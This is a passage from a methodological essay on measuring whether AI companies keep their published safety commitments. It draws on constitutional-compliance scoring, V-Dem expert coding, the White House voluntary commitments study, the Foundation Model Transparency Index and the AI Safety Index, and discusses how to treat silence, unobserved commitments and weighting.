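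A lab can improve its result on all three measures by deleting promises that it breaks. If Lab B removes its two broken commitments and changes nothing else, its share rises from 0.8 to 1.0, its 1/0/0.5 score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and its promise-minus-practice difference falls from 0.2 to zero. The 1/0/0.5 score does fall by 0.05 each time a lab deletes a promise that it keeps, whereas the difference improves even then, as long as the lab continues the practice. One remedy is to calculate a second set of scores against the previous version of the policy. Lab B's share and 1/0/0.5 score would both still be 0.8 on that version, so readers could see that the improvement came from editing.

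### Scoring constitutions since 1900

Gutmann and colleagues applied their rule to 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020, which gave them more than 10,000 country-years. The rules fall into four areas:

- property rights and the rule of law (private property, judicial independence, equality before the law, and the rule of law itself)
- political rights (freedom of association, freedom of assembly, and the right to form parties)
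- civil rights (free media, free speech, free movement, and religious freedom)
- basic human rights (the right to life, freedom from slavery, and protection from torture)

The database takes constitutional promises from the Comparative Constitutions Project and evidence on practice from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which more than 3,500 country experts rate political institutions. It includes a rule only if both sources cover it. Earlier researchers matched promises to practice less strictly. Law and Versteeg used literacy and life expectancy as stand-ins for the rights to education and health, and another team compared 21 constitutional promises of religious freedom with 65 kinds of restriction that didn't match them one to one.

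AI Lab Watch scored AI companies' conduct, while Stelling and colleagues scored their written frameworks on a different scale. Subtracting the conduct scores from the framework scores would give Meta a gap of 16 points and Google DeepMind no gap, but neither result would show that the company had kept or broken any particular promise.

Gutmann and colleagues use V-Dem's ratings, which typically have five levels, to decide whether a government keeps a rule. They count the top two levels as kept and anything lower as broken. They read the second level as allowing for weaker enforcement but not for intentional or systematic disregard by the government. For freedom of assembly, this level covers a state that generally allows peaceful assemblies but arbitrarily denies the right in rare cases.

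The standard for what counts as a promise is more lenient than the standard for what counts as keeping it. When a rule has two text indicators, such as a guarantee of media freedom and a ban on censorship, either is enough to establish a promise. When a rule has several indicators of practice, all of them must reach the top two levels. Judicial independence, for instance, requires good ratings for both the highest court and the lower courts. This seems reasonable for constitutions, but it makes a rule with many indicators of practice harder to keep than a rule with one, and a codebook for AI policies should avoid creating that difference by accident.

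A yes-or-no cut-off also loses information. A developer that tests nine of its ten models would probably count as keeping its promise to test them all, while one that tests seven might get the same zero as one that tests none. Law and Versteeg's partial points avoid this, but they require more detailed evidence than outsiders usually have about AI companies. The right cut-off probably depends on the duty. Rare lapses may be tolerable when a developer promises to update a web page each quarter, but one lapse can completely defeat a promise to keep dangerous models away from the public.

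### From fourteen rules to one number

A simple mean gives every rule equal weight. Gutmann and colleagues instead use factor analysis within each of the four areas. This statistical method estimates a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, from several indicators that tend to rise and fall together. It gives more weight to indicators that are more representative of the others in their area. The researchers found one dominant factor in each area, averaged the four results, and rescaled that average to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0 thus means average compliance for the whole dataset. For 2010 to 2019, the Czech Republic and Lithuania had the highest score (1.97) and Eritrea had the lowest (−1.73).

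Factor analysis is poorly suited to AI companies at present. It needs many cases to estimate the weights, and METR found only twelve companies with a published framework. It also gives more weight to typical behavior, so it could underweight the most important commitment in a framework, which may be unlike all the others. A plain mean, or one with openly chosen weights, is easier to defend.

Gutmann and colleagues also scored the same data with Law and Versteeg's share. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.92, so the choice of formula makes little difference overall for constitutions. This is probably because the average constitution in the database promises about nine of the 14 rules and, as the rearranged formula above shows, the two measures converge as promises approach the full list. They diverge most for texts that promise very little, like Lab A's. Safety frameworks vary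 widely in what they cover, so a correlation of 0.92 can't be assumed for AI companies.

The database can also show when a country's record underwent a lasting change. Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak (2025), in *Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited*, count a transition into compliance only if a country's score rises by more than one standard deviation of its own historical scores and the gain lasts for five years. They found 117 such transitions between 1960 and 2020, ten of them in 1990. The first AI safety framework dates from 2023, so nobody could apply a five-year test yet, but a shorter waiting period would help separate a real improvement from one good quarter.

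### Comparing the scores with direct ratings

V-Dem also asks its experts directly how far members of the executive respect the constitution. Their answers correlate at 0.67 with the 1/0/0.5 scores and at 0.73 with the share. This agreement is moderate, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because V-Dem's experts also supplied the ratings of practice behind both measures.

On the direct question, the experts rate China today above the United States, which Gutmann and colleagues find difficult to justify. The direct ratings also show dramatic improvement in China over the past century, while the 1/0/0.5 scores show a decline. Gutmann and colleagues suggest that the experts may have different constitutional rules in mind, or may hold undemocratic countries to a different standard. Possibly the experts were instead answering a narrower question correctly, since rulers can easily respect a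 constitution that barely constrains them. V-Dem doesn't record how each expert understood "respect the constitution", so nobody can tell which explanation is right. Some experts even rated compliance in years when the country had no constitution of its own, such as Algeria before 1962.

If experts were asked only "Does this company follow its safety policy?", one might think of missed deadlines, another of whether the company's models are dangerous, and a third of its reputation. Scores built from individual commitments let readers trace a surprising result to the entry that caused it.

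### What goes with higher compliance

Gutmann and colleagues used their scores to test whether certain features of a constitution are associated with better compliance. They compared each country with itself over time, adjusting for worldwide trends and the number of rules promised. Constitutions that allow the dismissal of a head of state or government for violating constitutional rules scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on compliance. For constitutions that require officeholders to swear an oath, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. About a quarter of the observations had a dismissal rule and 81 percent had an oath requirement.

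Gutmann and colleagues lean towards the view that penalties work better than solemn words, but other reforms may explain the result. Countries often rewrite their constitutions when they become more democratic, and democracy has a correlation of 0.72 with compliance. A dismissal rule may have been adopted alongside other reforms that improved compliance. Gutmann and colleagues say that future research might re-examine the result with a more elaborate method. For AI, the finding is a good reason to record the stated consequence of each commitment and then check whether commitments with real consequences are kept more often. It doesn't establish that adding a penalty clause would make a company comply.

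Evidence is mixed on whether countries that promise more do worse in practice. In Gutmann and colleagues' data, countries comply with constitutions that promise more of the 14 rules about as well as with those that promise fewer. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, counted 102 possible rights in the constitutions of up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018, and found that countries promising many rights tend to treat people worse. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile in the number of rights was associated with a human rights score about half a standard deviation lower. Among 96 newly adopted constitutions, countries whose new texts were in the top quarter for number of rights later had scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest.

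The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Gutmann and colleagues measured whether governments keep 14 classic promises, while Chilton and Versteeg counted a much longer list of promises and measured how well governments protect human rights in general. Chilton and Versteeg argue that no government can fulfill a very long list, so it picks the rights it likes and can cite one right as a reason for violating another. In their Russian case study, Putin used the protection of children and the family to justify restrictions on free speech. They acknowledge they can't prove that long lists cause worse protection, because countries don't get their constitutions at random.

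A long safety framework could give a company room for excuses. The company might cite its commitment to security when it withholds test results it had promised to publish, and sometimes that reason would be valid. Coders should note such conflicts between commitments and be wary of treating a high P as good in itself. A lab can raise its 1/0/0.5 score by adding promises that are easy to keep.

### Bounds for unobserved commitments

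So far the examples have assumed that outsiders know which promises a lab kept. Suppose now that they can verify only five of the eight commitments that Lab B kept. They know that B broke two, and the other three are unobserved. If B broke all three, its share would be 5/10, and if it kept all three, its share would be 8/10. All that outsiders can say is that the share lies between 0.5 and 0.8. With *V* for the promises that outsiders have verified as kept and *U* for those they can't observe, the general rule is

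V / P ≤ share ≤ (V + U) / P

The width of the range is U/P, here 0.3. No statistical technique can narrow it without more evidence or an added assumption. The calculation doesn't make 0.65 more likely than 0.5 or 0.8, whereas the middle values in a survey's margin of error are the most likely. The range also allows only for missing evidence, so it will be wrong if coders have misjudged any of the seven commitments they could observe.

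A common shortcut is to leave out the unobserved commitments, which would give Lab B 5/7, or about 0.71. This assumes that the lab keeps its unobserved commitments as often as its observed ones, which is doubtful because companies have more reason to publish evidence of success than of failure. The shortcut also rewards secrecy. If Lab B concealed its two breaches as well, its score would rise to 5/5, while the range would widen to between 0.5 and 1.0, with the lower bound unchanged.

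Scoring each unobserved commitment as 0.5 is also a mistake, because the 1/0/0.5 rule already uses that value for silence. A reader of the final score couldn't tell a lab that made a promise and hid the result from one that never made the promise.

The missing evidence also affects the comparison with Lab A. On the 1/0/0.5 score, B's 0.8 becomes a range from 0.5 to 0.8, which includes A's 0.6, so outsiders can no longer tell which lab is ahead. They could settle it by verifying that B kept two of the three unobserved commitments, which would raise its lower bound to 0.7. On the share, A is still ahead even if B kept all three. Checking first whether a ranking holds across the whole range can therefore save the effort of narrowing it. Where companies control the evidence, ranking them by their lower bounds would give them a reason to release more of it, though it would be unfair to describe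 a low lower bound as proof of misconduct.

Duties that have not yet been triggered should stay out of both K and P, but their number should be reported alongside the two figures. An untestable clause is closer to silence than to a promise, so it should be left out of the share and score 0.5 under the 1/0/0.5 rule.

### Weights and grave breaches

A plain average counts a late web page and an unsafe release as one breach each. Chilton and Versteeg give a constitutional version of the problem, in which a bill of rights lists the prohibition of torture alongside a right to enjoy the city. The usual answer is to give each commitment a weight, *w*, and to calculate

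weighted share = (total weight of promises kept) / (total weight of all promises)

Suppose one of Lab B's ten commitments is to withhold a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. We give it a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the total is 19. If B broke that commitment and one other, its weighted share is 8/19, or 0.42. If B kept it and broke two minor ones, the weighted share is 17/19, or 0.89. The unweighted share is 0.8 in both cases. Weights also increase the uncertainty from missing evidence. If the important commitment is one of the three unobserved ones, B's weighted share could be anywhere from 5/19 to 17/19, or 0.26 to 0.89, and we learn almost nothing from the score.

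The weights need their own justification. Foldvari (2016), in *De Facto Versus de Jure Political Institutions in the Long-Run*, criticizes a widely used democracy index, polity2, for adding up components with arbitrary weights. Limits on the chief executive's power contribute four of the maximum ten points, while openness in recruiting executives contributes only one. Foldvari warns that using such a total in later statistical analysis will bias the results unless the weights happen to be right. He also points out that the components overlap. Openness and competitiveness in recruiting executives had a correlation of 0.88 in 2000, so the index partly counts the same thing twice.

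Weighting every clause equally can still favor some commitments over others, since a framework with six clauses about publishing documents and one about halting development would give publication six times the influence. Coders can reduce the problem by grouping related clauses before they average, and an expert panel could then weight the groups. Publishing the score under several plausible sets of weights would also help, because readers could see, for example, if Lab B beats Lab A only when halting development counts for less than three times as much as publishing a report.

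Even with good weights, a lab can make up for a grave breach with enough minor successes. A lab with 100 equally weighted commitments loses only 0.01 for breaking one. If the broken commitment has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the lab still scores 99/109, or 0.91. That looks like an excellent record, even if the breach was releasing a model that was too dangerous to release under the lab's own policy. Averaging makes sense when good conduct in one area compensates for bad conduct in another, but punctual reports don't make an unsafe release safer.

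The alternative is a veto, under which breaking any critical duty caps the whole score. Gutmann and colleagues do something like this on a small scale, letting a poor rating for the lower courts cancel a good one for the highest court. But the result then depends heavily on which duties count as critical and whether the evidence for a single breach is sound. A disputed case, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, could decide a company's entire score. It seems better to keep the average for ordinary commitments and list breaches of critical duties separately, with the evidence and the company's reply. Researchers should choose the critical duties before examining any company's conduct. They should also report how many of those duties are unobserved, because finding no breaches means little if nobody could have detected one.

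## Scoring companies from what they publish

Every formula for the gap needs evidence of what a company did, and the easiest to get is what the company has published. For each commitment, a researcher searches the company's blog posts, technical reports and policies for proof that the company kept it, and awards a point if the proof is there. This requires no access to the company, and anyone can check the result. But companies don't write about everything they do, so the researcher has to decide what to record when a search finds nothing.

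### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether each of the 16 companies had kept its commitments.

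They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. For example, one sentence about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children became four indicators. The excerpts were often too vague to score, so the team also wrote criteria for each one. For instance, a company counts as empowering its trust and safety team if its documents identify such a team and indicate that the team has the resources or authority to address risks.

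The team accepted as evidence only what the companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents. Then, for each pair of company and indicator, they ran a query through Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the pages it linked to. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs as 1 or 0, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

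The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the pairs. That gives a κ of only about 0.5, assuming each scorer awarded points about as often as the team eventually did. Wang and colleagues say the commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement.

The companies averaged 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators) and Apple last with 13.3 percent (4 of 30), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten.

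| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to trace AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) | 3 | 35% |
| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
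| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The top score, for watermarking, is inflated. The commitment covers audio and images, and Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that had no flagship model producing either. The other eight companies averaged 83.9 percent, which is still the highest of any commitment.

A similar default explains why the paper contains two averages for weight security, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Palantir, a data analytics company, gets full marks for protecting model weights in the detailed scores because, as far as the team knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Giving it zero instead produces the 17 percent average. Seven of Palantir's 14 points came from duties that didn't apply to it. Leaving those duties out, as one should with any commitment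 that doesn't apply, would lower its overall score from 47 percent (14/30) to 30 percent (7/23).

A high score is also weak evidence that the commitments had any effect. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. The search covered everything since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first seven signatories scored higher because their existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

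### When the search finds nothing

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public documentation. They acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the others privately. They still consider the rule appropriate because the companies made high-profile public promises and had spoken in favor of transparency. One stated aim of the commitments was also to earn public trust, which is difficult without disclosure. The rule is also fair in the sense that every company can raise its score by publishing more.

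These are good reasons to criticize a company for its silence, but they don't show that it broke its other promises. A company that has excellent security but never mentions it gets the same zero as a company with no security. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Stelling and colleagues also gave zero for silence, but they were scoring the text of safety frameworks, so a zero correctly recorded that a clause was missing.

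Whether a company's silence breaks a commitment depends on what it committed to do. If it promised to publish safety evaluations and a careful search finds none, it has broken the promise. The point for reporting evaluations of severe risks, which only five of the 16 companies earned, therefore measures conduct. Silence about rewards for reporting flaws is nearly as clear, because outsiders can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of (although some programs, including one of Anthropic's, are by invitation only). The 34 percent score for that commitment is fairly good evidence that companies fell short. The 23 percent score for weight security is lower but harder to interpret, since a company may have sound reasons not to describe its defenses to potential thieves.

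Silence is harder to excuse from companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 because, according to the law firm Freshfields, they explicitly promised to be publicly transparent about how they implemented them. A coder can safely record a signatory's silence about implementation as a breach of at least that promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published their promised safety framework when METR compiled the page.

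A zero in the White House study can also mean several things. Adobe received 19 zeros. For nine, the team found something relevant but judged it insufficient. For example, Adobe red-teamed its image generator, but its documents didn't make clear which risks it had tested for. For the other ten, the team found nothing relevant. Three of these concerned duties to publish something, where silence is a breach. The other seven concerned conduct that Adobe could have carried out without documenting it publicly, such as restricting access to model weights. Adobe's published score is 37 percent (11/30), but if it had done all seven, its score would be 60 percent (18/30). The true range is probably wider, because the red-teaming might have met the standard too.

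### Three ways to code silence

Suppose Lab C and Lab D have each made ten promises about their internal conduct, and all twenty have been triggered. Lab C's documents show that it kept six and broke three, and contain no information about the other one. Lab D's documents show that it kept four, and contain no information about the other six.

| How silence is coded | Lab C | Lab D | Better lab |
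|---|---|---|---|
| As 0 | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% | C |
| As missing (left out) | 6/9 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% | D |
| As a range | 60% to 70% | 40% to 100% | Unclear |

Coding silence as missing gives Lab D a perfect score based on four promises. Coding it as zero puts Lab C ahead, which may or may not be right. Only the range of possible scores reflects what outsiders know (see the earlier discussion of bounds for unobserved commitments).

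The bottom of each range equals the score under the zero rule. After removing the duties that didn't apply, readers can therefore treat Wang and colleagues' scores as approximate lower bounds on compliance. On this reading, OpenAI kept at least 83 percent of its commitments and Apple at least 13 percent.

Even these lower bounds assume that the points were deserved, and some points rest on thin evidence. Anthropic got the point for a program to detect insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that one existed. This treats a written policy as proof of practice, an inference that a study of the gap should avoid. Wang and colleagues also chose to award points for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organizations, while noting that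 end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter coder would give credit only for evidence of an action, such as a dated test report, and would record policy statements separately.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

If these scores largely measure disclosure, it makes sense to measure disclosure directly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has done this since 2023. It scores developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) against 100 indicators, with one point for each item of information a company adequately discloses. A point usually doesn't depend on whether the information is flattering. For example, a company that reports its carbon emissions from training gets the same point whether they were high or low.

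The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Two scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of the company-indicator pairs, which gives a κ of roughly 0.8 by the same approximation as before. Agreement was much higher than in the White House study, probably because the index team could write precise indicators rather than interpret somebody else's vague ones. The two studies share two authors, Klyman and Bommasani, so the index isn't an independent check on the approach.

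| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

AI21 Labs, the only other company in both editions, scored 66 in 2025 after a small fall.

The 17-point drop in the average overstates how much companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The team also made several others stricter. In 2024, any clear description of a model's capabilities earned a point, whereas the new indicator requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for. Four companies were new to the index, and all scored below the average.

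Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. In the earlier edition, it also received credit for explaining how it enforced its usage policies through automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and suspensions. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the documentation for o3, the OpenAI model they scored in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

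Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Seven disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk, but only three disclosed evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Outsiders could therefore often learn what a company's limits were, but not whether its safeguards would keep a model within them.

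A high transparency score doesn't imply a good safety record. IBM led the index, but in the White House study it scored zero for both red-teaming and weight security. OpenAI led the White House study and scored only 35 on the index. Much of the difference arises because about a third of the index covers training data, computing power and other inputs that have little to do with the White House commitments. The index also awards a point for releasing a model's weights to the public, which may help researchers but makes it impossible to keep those weights from people who would misuse them.

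### Searching harder, and asking

The index also provides evidence that careful searches, whether by people or machines, miss some published information, and the zero rule counts each miss as a failure. Six of the 13 companies didn't submit a report, so the team searched for their disclosures and ran an AI agent on the same task. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the people found information that the agent had missed on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found.

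Asking the company also helps. The team sent all 13 companies their draft scores and invited corrections. Companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Wang and colleagues describe no such step for the White House study. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored about twice as high as those that left the reports to the team. Greater openness may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The gap was much smaller on six indicators where the evidence had to be public already, such as a log of changes to the model, with averages of 4.6 points against 3.5.

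In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies had disclosed nothing about the security of their model weights by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of those disclosures. The two studies cover different companies and apply different standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some companies may also have improved their security during 2025. But it seems likely that at least some of the companies that scored zero in the White House study had protections they hadn't described.

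Coders should record a company's refusal to answer separately from silence. Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk of revealing trade secrets. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27. A refusal shows that the researchers didn't merely overlook a document, though it doesn't show whether the company kept its promise. Readers can also judge any reason the company gives.

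### The penalty for openness

A company that publishes more gives assessors more failures to find. For example, Anthropic's late round of evaluations is publicly known because Anthropic reported it. A competitor that never published the dates of its tests could have been months late without anyone outside the company knowing.

How much admitting a broken promise hurts a company's score depends on how the assessor codes silence. Suppose Lab D admits that it broke two of the six promises on which it had been silent. If silence counts as zero, its score stays at 40 percent, because it had no points for those promises. If silence counts as missing, its score falls from 100 percent to 67 percent (4/6), whereas publishing good news would have left it at 100 percent. If the assessor reports a range, the lower bound stays at 40 percent and the upper bound falls from 100 to 80 percent.

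Like a ranking by lower bounds, the zero rule gives companies a reason to publish proof of good conduct and doesn't lower their scores for admitting to bad conduct. But admitting to it can have other consequences. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. Journalists and regulators can also quote an admitted breach, but they can do little with an unexplained zero in a table.

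Companies can avoid some assessments. Stanford CRFM's summary of its 2025 results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. The team scored six of the others anyway, but gave no score to Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part. Meta took part and scored 31. Assessors who want companies to cooperate should score the most important ones whether or not they take part.

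A better remedy is to give each company two scores. The disclosure score is the share of its commitments that outsiders can check from the evidence it has published. The conduct score is the range of possible values for the share it kept. Before its admission, Lab D would have scored 40 percent for disclosure and 40 to 100 percent for conduct. Afterwards it would have scored 60 percent and 40 to 80 percent. Readers could see that the lab had become more open and that it had broken 20 percent of its commitments. Lab C, with 90 percent for disclosure and 60 to 70 percent for conduct, would no longer look worse than a lab that had hidden most of its record.

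Two rules would make the disclosure score harder to game. A vague statement that the company takes security seriously should earn no points, because it doesn't help anyone decide whether the company kept a promise. For each known breach, coders should record who disclosed it, so that a company doesn't get credit for openness about a breach that someone else exposed.

An index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates making safety commitments from reporting on them. One indicator covers the commitments, based on lists of signatories, and another covers disclosure of how they were implemented, based on progress reports. Neither measures whether companies kept their commitments, and progress reports can't settle that on their own because companies choose what to put in them.

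## Expert ratings of how policies work in practice

A company's documents can show whether it published a test report on time, but judging whether the tests were any good takes technical knowledge. Political scientists often answer such questions by *expert coding*, in which several specialists independently rate a case on a fixed scale and researchers combine their ratings. The largest project of this kind is V-Dem, which supplied the evidence on practice for Gutmann and colleagues' compliance scores. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 country experts have contributed to the project and that its data cover 182 countries.

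### From opinions to scores

V-Dem has research assistants answer factual questions, such as what share of seats the largest party holds. Its experts rate things that nobody can simply look up, such as how free a country is from political killings, which many governments try to hide. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns the experts' answers into scores.

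About five experts independently rate each country in each year on a scale from 0 to 4, and each number has a plain-language description. On the question about killings, a 2 means killings happen occasionally but top leaders typically don't incite or approve them. A 3 means there are a few isolated cases, and a 4 means there are none.

Two experts may still disagree, either because one is stricter about what counts as "occasionally" or because one has missed some evidence. V-Dem's statistical model treats these as separate problems. Let *z* be the true level of whatever the experts are rating, on a continuous scale. Each rater perceives *z* with some random error, whose typical size is *σ*. Each rater also has personal thresholds, *τ*, which are the points on the continuous scale where that rater switches from one answer to the next. If we number the answers from 1 upwards, the probability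 that a rater gives answer *k* is

Pr(rating = k) = F[(τₖ − z) / σ] − F[(τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ]

where F(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so the first threshold is minus infinity and the last is plus infinity.

Suppose two raters must say whether a company's safety framework is "enforced" or "not enforced". The company's true level is 0.5, and both raters have an error size of 1. With only two answers, each rater has a single threshold that matters, and the equation becomes

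Pr("enforced") = 1 − F[(τ − z) / σ]

A strict rater with a threshold of 1 says "enforced" with probability 1 − F(0.5), or 0.31. A lenient rater with a threshold of 0 says it with probability 1 − F(−0.5), or 0.69. They will disagree about this company 57 percent of the time. If the strict rater judges only Company A, the lenient one judges only Company B, and both companies are at 0.5, B will be rated higher 48 percent of the time and lower only 10 percent, even though the companies behave identically.

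The size of the lenient rater's error also affects the probability of "enforced". If the error size were 3, the probability would fall to 0.57, and if it were 0.25, the probability would be 0.98. V-Dem therefore gives more weight to raters who seem to make smaller errors.

### Finding out how strict each rater is

If one country's experts all answer 4 and another's all answer 2, the countries may differ, or the experts may be using the scale differently. Researchers can tell which only if some experts have rated the same cases, and most V-Dem experts rate just one country. V-Dem therefore recruits "bridge" coders, who rate a second country over a long period, and "lateral" coders, who rate several other countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also used *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented cases with no country name or date. Any expert can rate these vignettes because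 they require no knowledge of a particular country.

Suppose the two raters from the example each judge 20 vignettes, all at a level of 0.5. The strict rater will call about 6 of them "enforced" and the lenient rater about 14, and researchers can estimate the raters' thresholds from those counts. But they need vignettes at several levels, because an unreliable rater can look like a strict one. A rater with a threshold of 1.5 and an error size of 2 would, like the strict rater, say "enforced" 31 percent of the time at a level of 0.5. At a level of 2.5, that rater would say it 69 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the strict, more reliable rater.

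V-Dem writes vignettes to fall near the boundaries between answers, where they give the most information about thresholds. The model uses their intended positions as first estimates, since a vignette may describe a better or worse case than its writer intended. If experts rank a question's vignettes inconsistently, the team writes new ones. It replaced about a fifth of its vignettes in 2018.

Where experts have few cases in common, the model stays close to the average of the raw ratings, weighted by each expert's stated confidence. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't correct for some experts rating more strictly than others in these cases. They still prefer this to starting every country in the middle of the scale. When they tried that, the Netherlands' score for political killings fell in 2013–2014, the only period in which every rater agreed there had been none.

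An expert who gives a country the same score for 30 years probably hasn't made 30 separate judgments, so V-Dem treats any stretch in which no expert's rating changes as one observation. Counting each year separately would make the experts look far more reliable than they are. V-Dem also tried tying each year's score to the previous year's, but Germany's good postwar ratings then raised its scores for the years of the Holocaust, which every rater had put in the lowest category. If AI companies' scores were tied together in this way, several good quarters could hide a very bad one.

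### A question and a vignette for AI companies

The question about political killings is a good template for questions about AI safety policies because it covers one practice and defines each answer by how often the killings happen and how leaders respond. An equivalent question for safety frameworks might be "Over the past year, how fully did the company carry out the dangerous-capability tests its framework required before release?"

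- 0: Not at all. The company routinely released models without the required tests, and its leaders approved.
- 1: Slightly. It often skipped or cut short major tests, and its leaders did little about it.
- 2: Partly. It ran most tests properly but occasionally skipped or cut short a major one.
- 3: Mostly. Lapses were isolated and minor, and the company corrected them.
- 4: Fully. It ran every required test properly.

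The instructions should tell raters to use the framework in force on each release date, ignore tests whose conditions had not been met, and not mark a company down for having a weak framework. Raters should also be able to answer "cannot tell" and state their confidence from 0 to 100, as V-Dem's experts do. A broader question about whether the company "follows its policy" would have the same weakness as V-Dem's single question on constitutional compliance.

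A vignette near the boundary between 2 and 3 might read:

> A company's framework requires biological, cyber and autonomy tests before every release. Last year the company released five models and completed all the tests for the first four. A rival then launched a similar product, and the company cut the cyber test for its fifth model from ten days to two. Its head of safety knew and did not object. The published report described the shorter test accurately.

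A strict rater will probably answer 2 because the company cut a major test short for commercial reasons and a senior manager knew, while a lenient rater may answer 3 because it was a single lapse and the company disclosed it. Other vignettes should vary the number of lapses and the leaders' response so that the set covers the whole scale.

Vignettes give every rater the same complete information, but raters of a real company must guess at what happened inside it. Two raters with identical thresholds could therefore agree on every vignette and still disagree about OpenAI. This limitation matters more for AI than for most of V-Dem's questions.

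### The AI Safety Index

The best-known expert rating of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition (summer 2026), seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. The graders include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

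The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from company documents, but also from safety benchmarks, journalism and outside research. They sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The reviewers received this evidence in grading sheets, along with background on relevant laws in China, the European Union and three American states.

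Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
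| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The other three domains are current harms, governance and accountability, and existential safety (planning for extreme risks from future systems). No company scored above D+ on existential safety.

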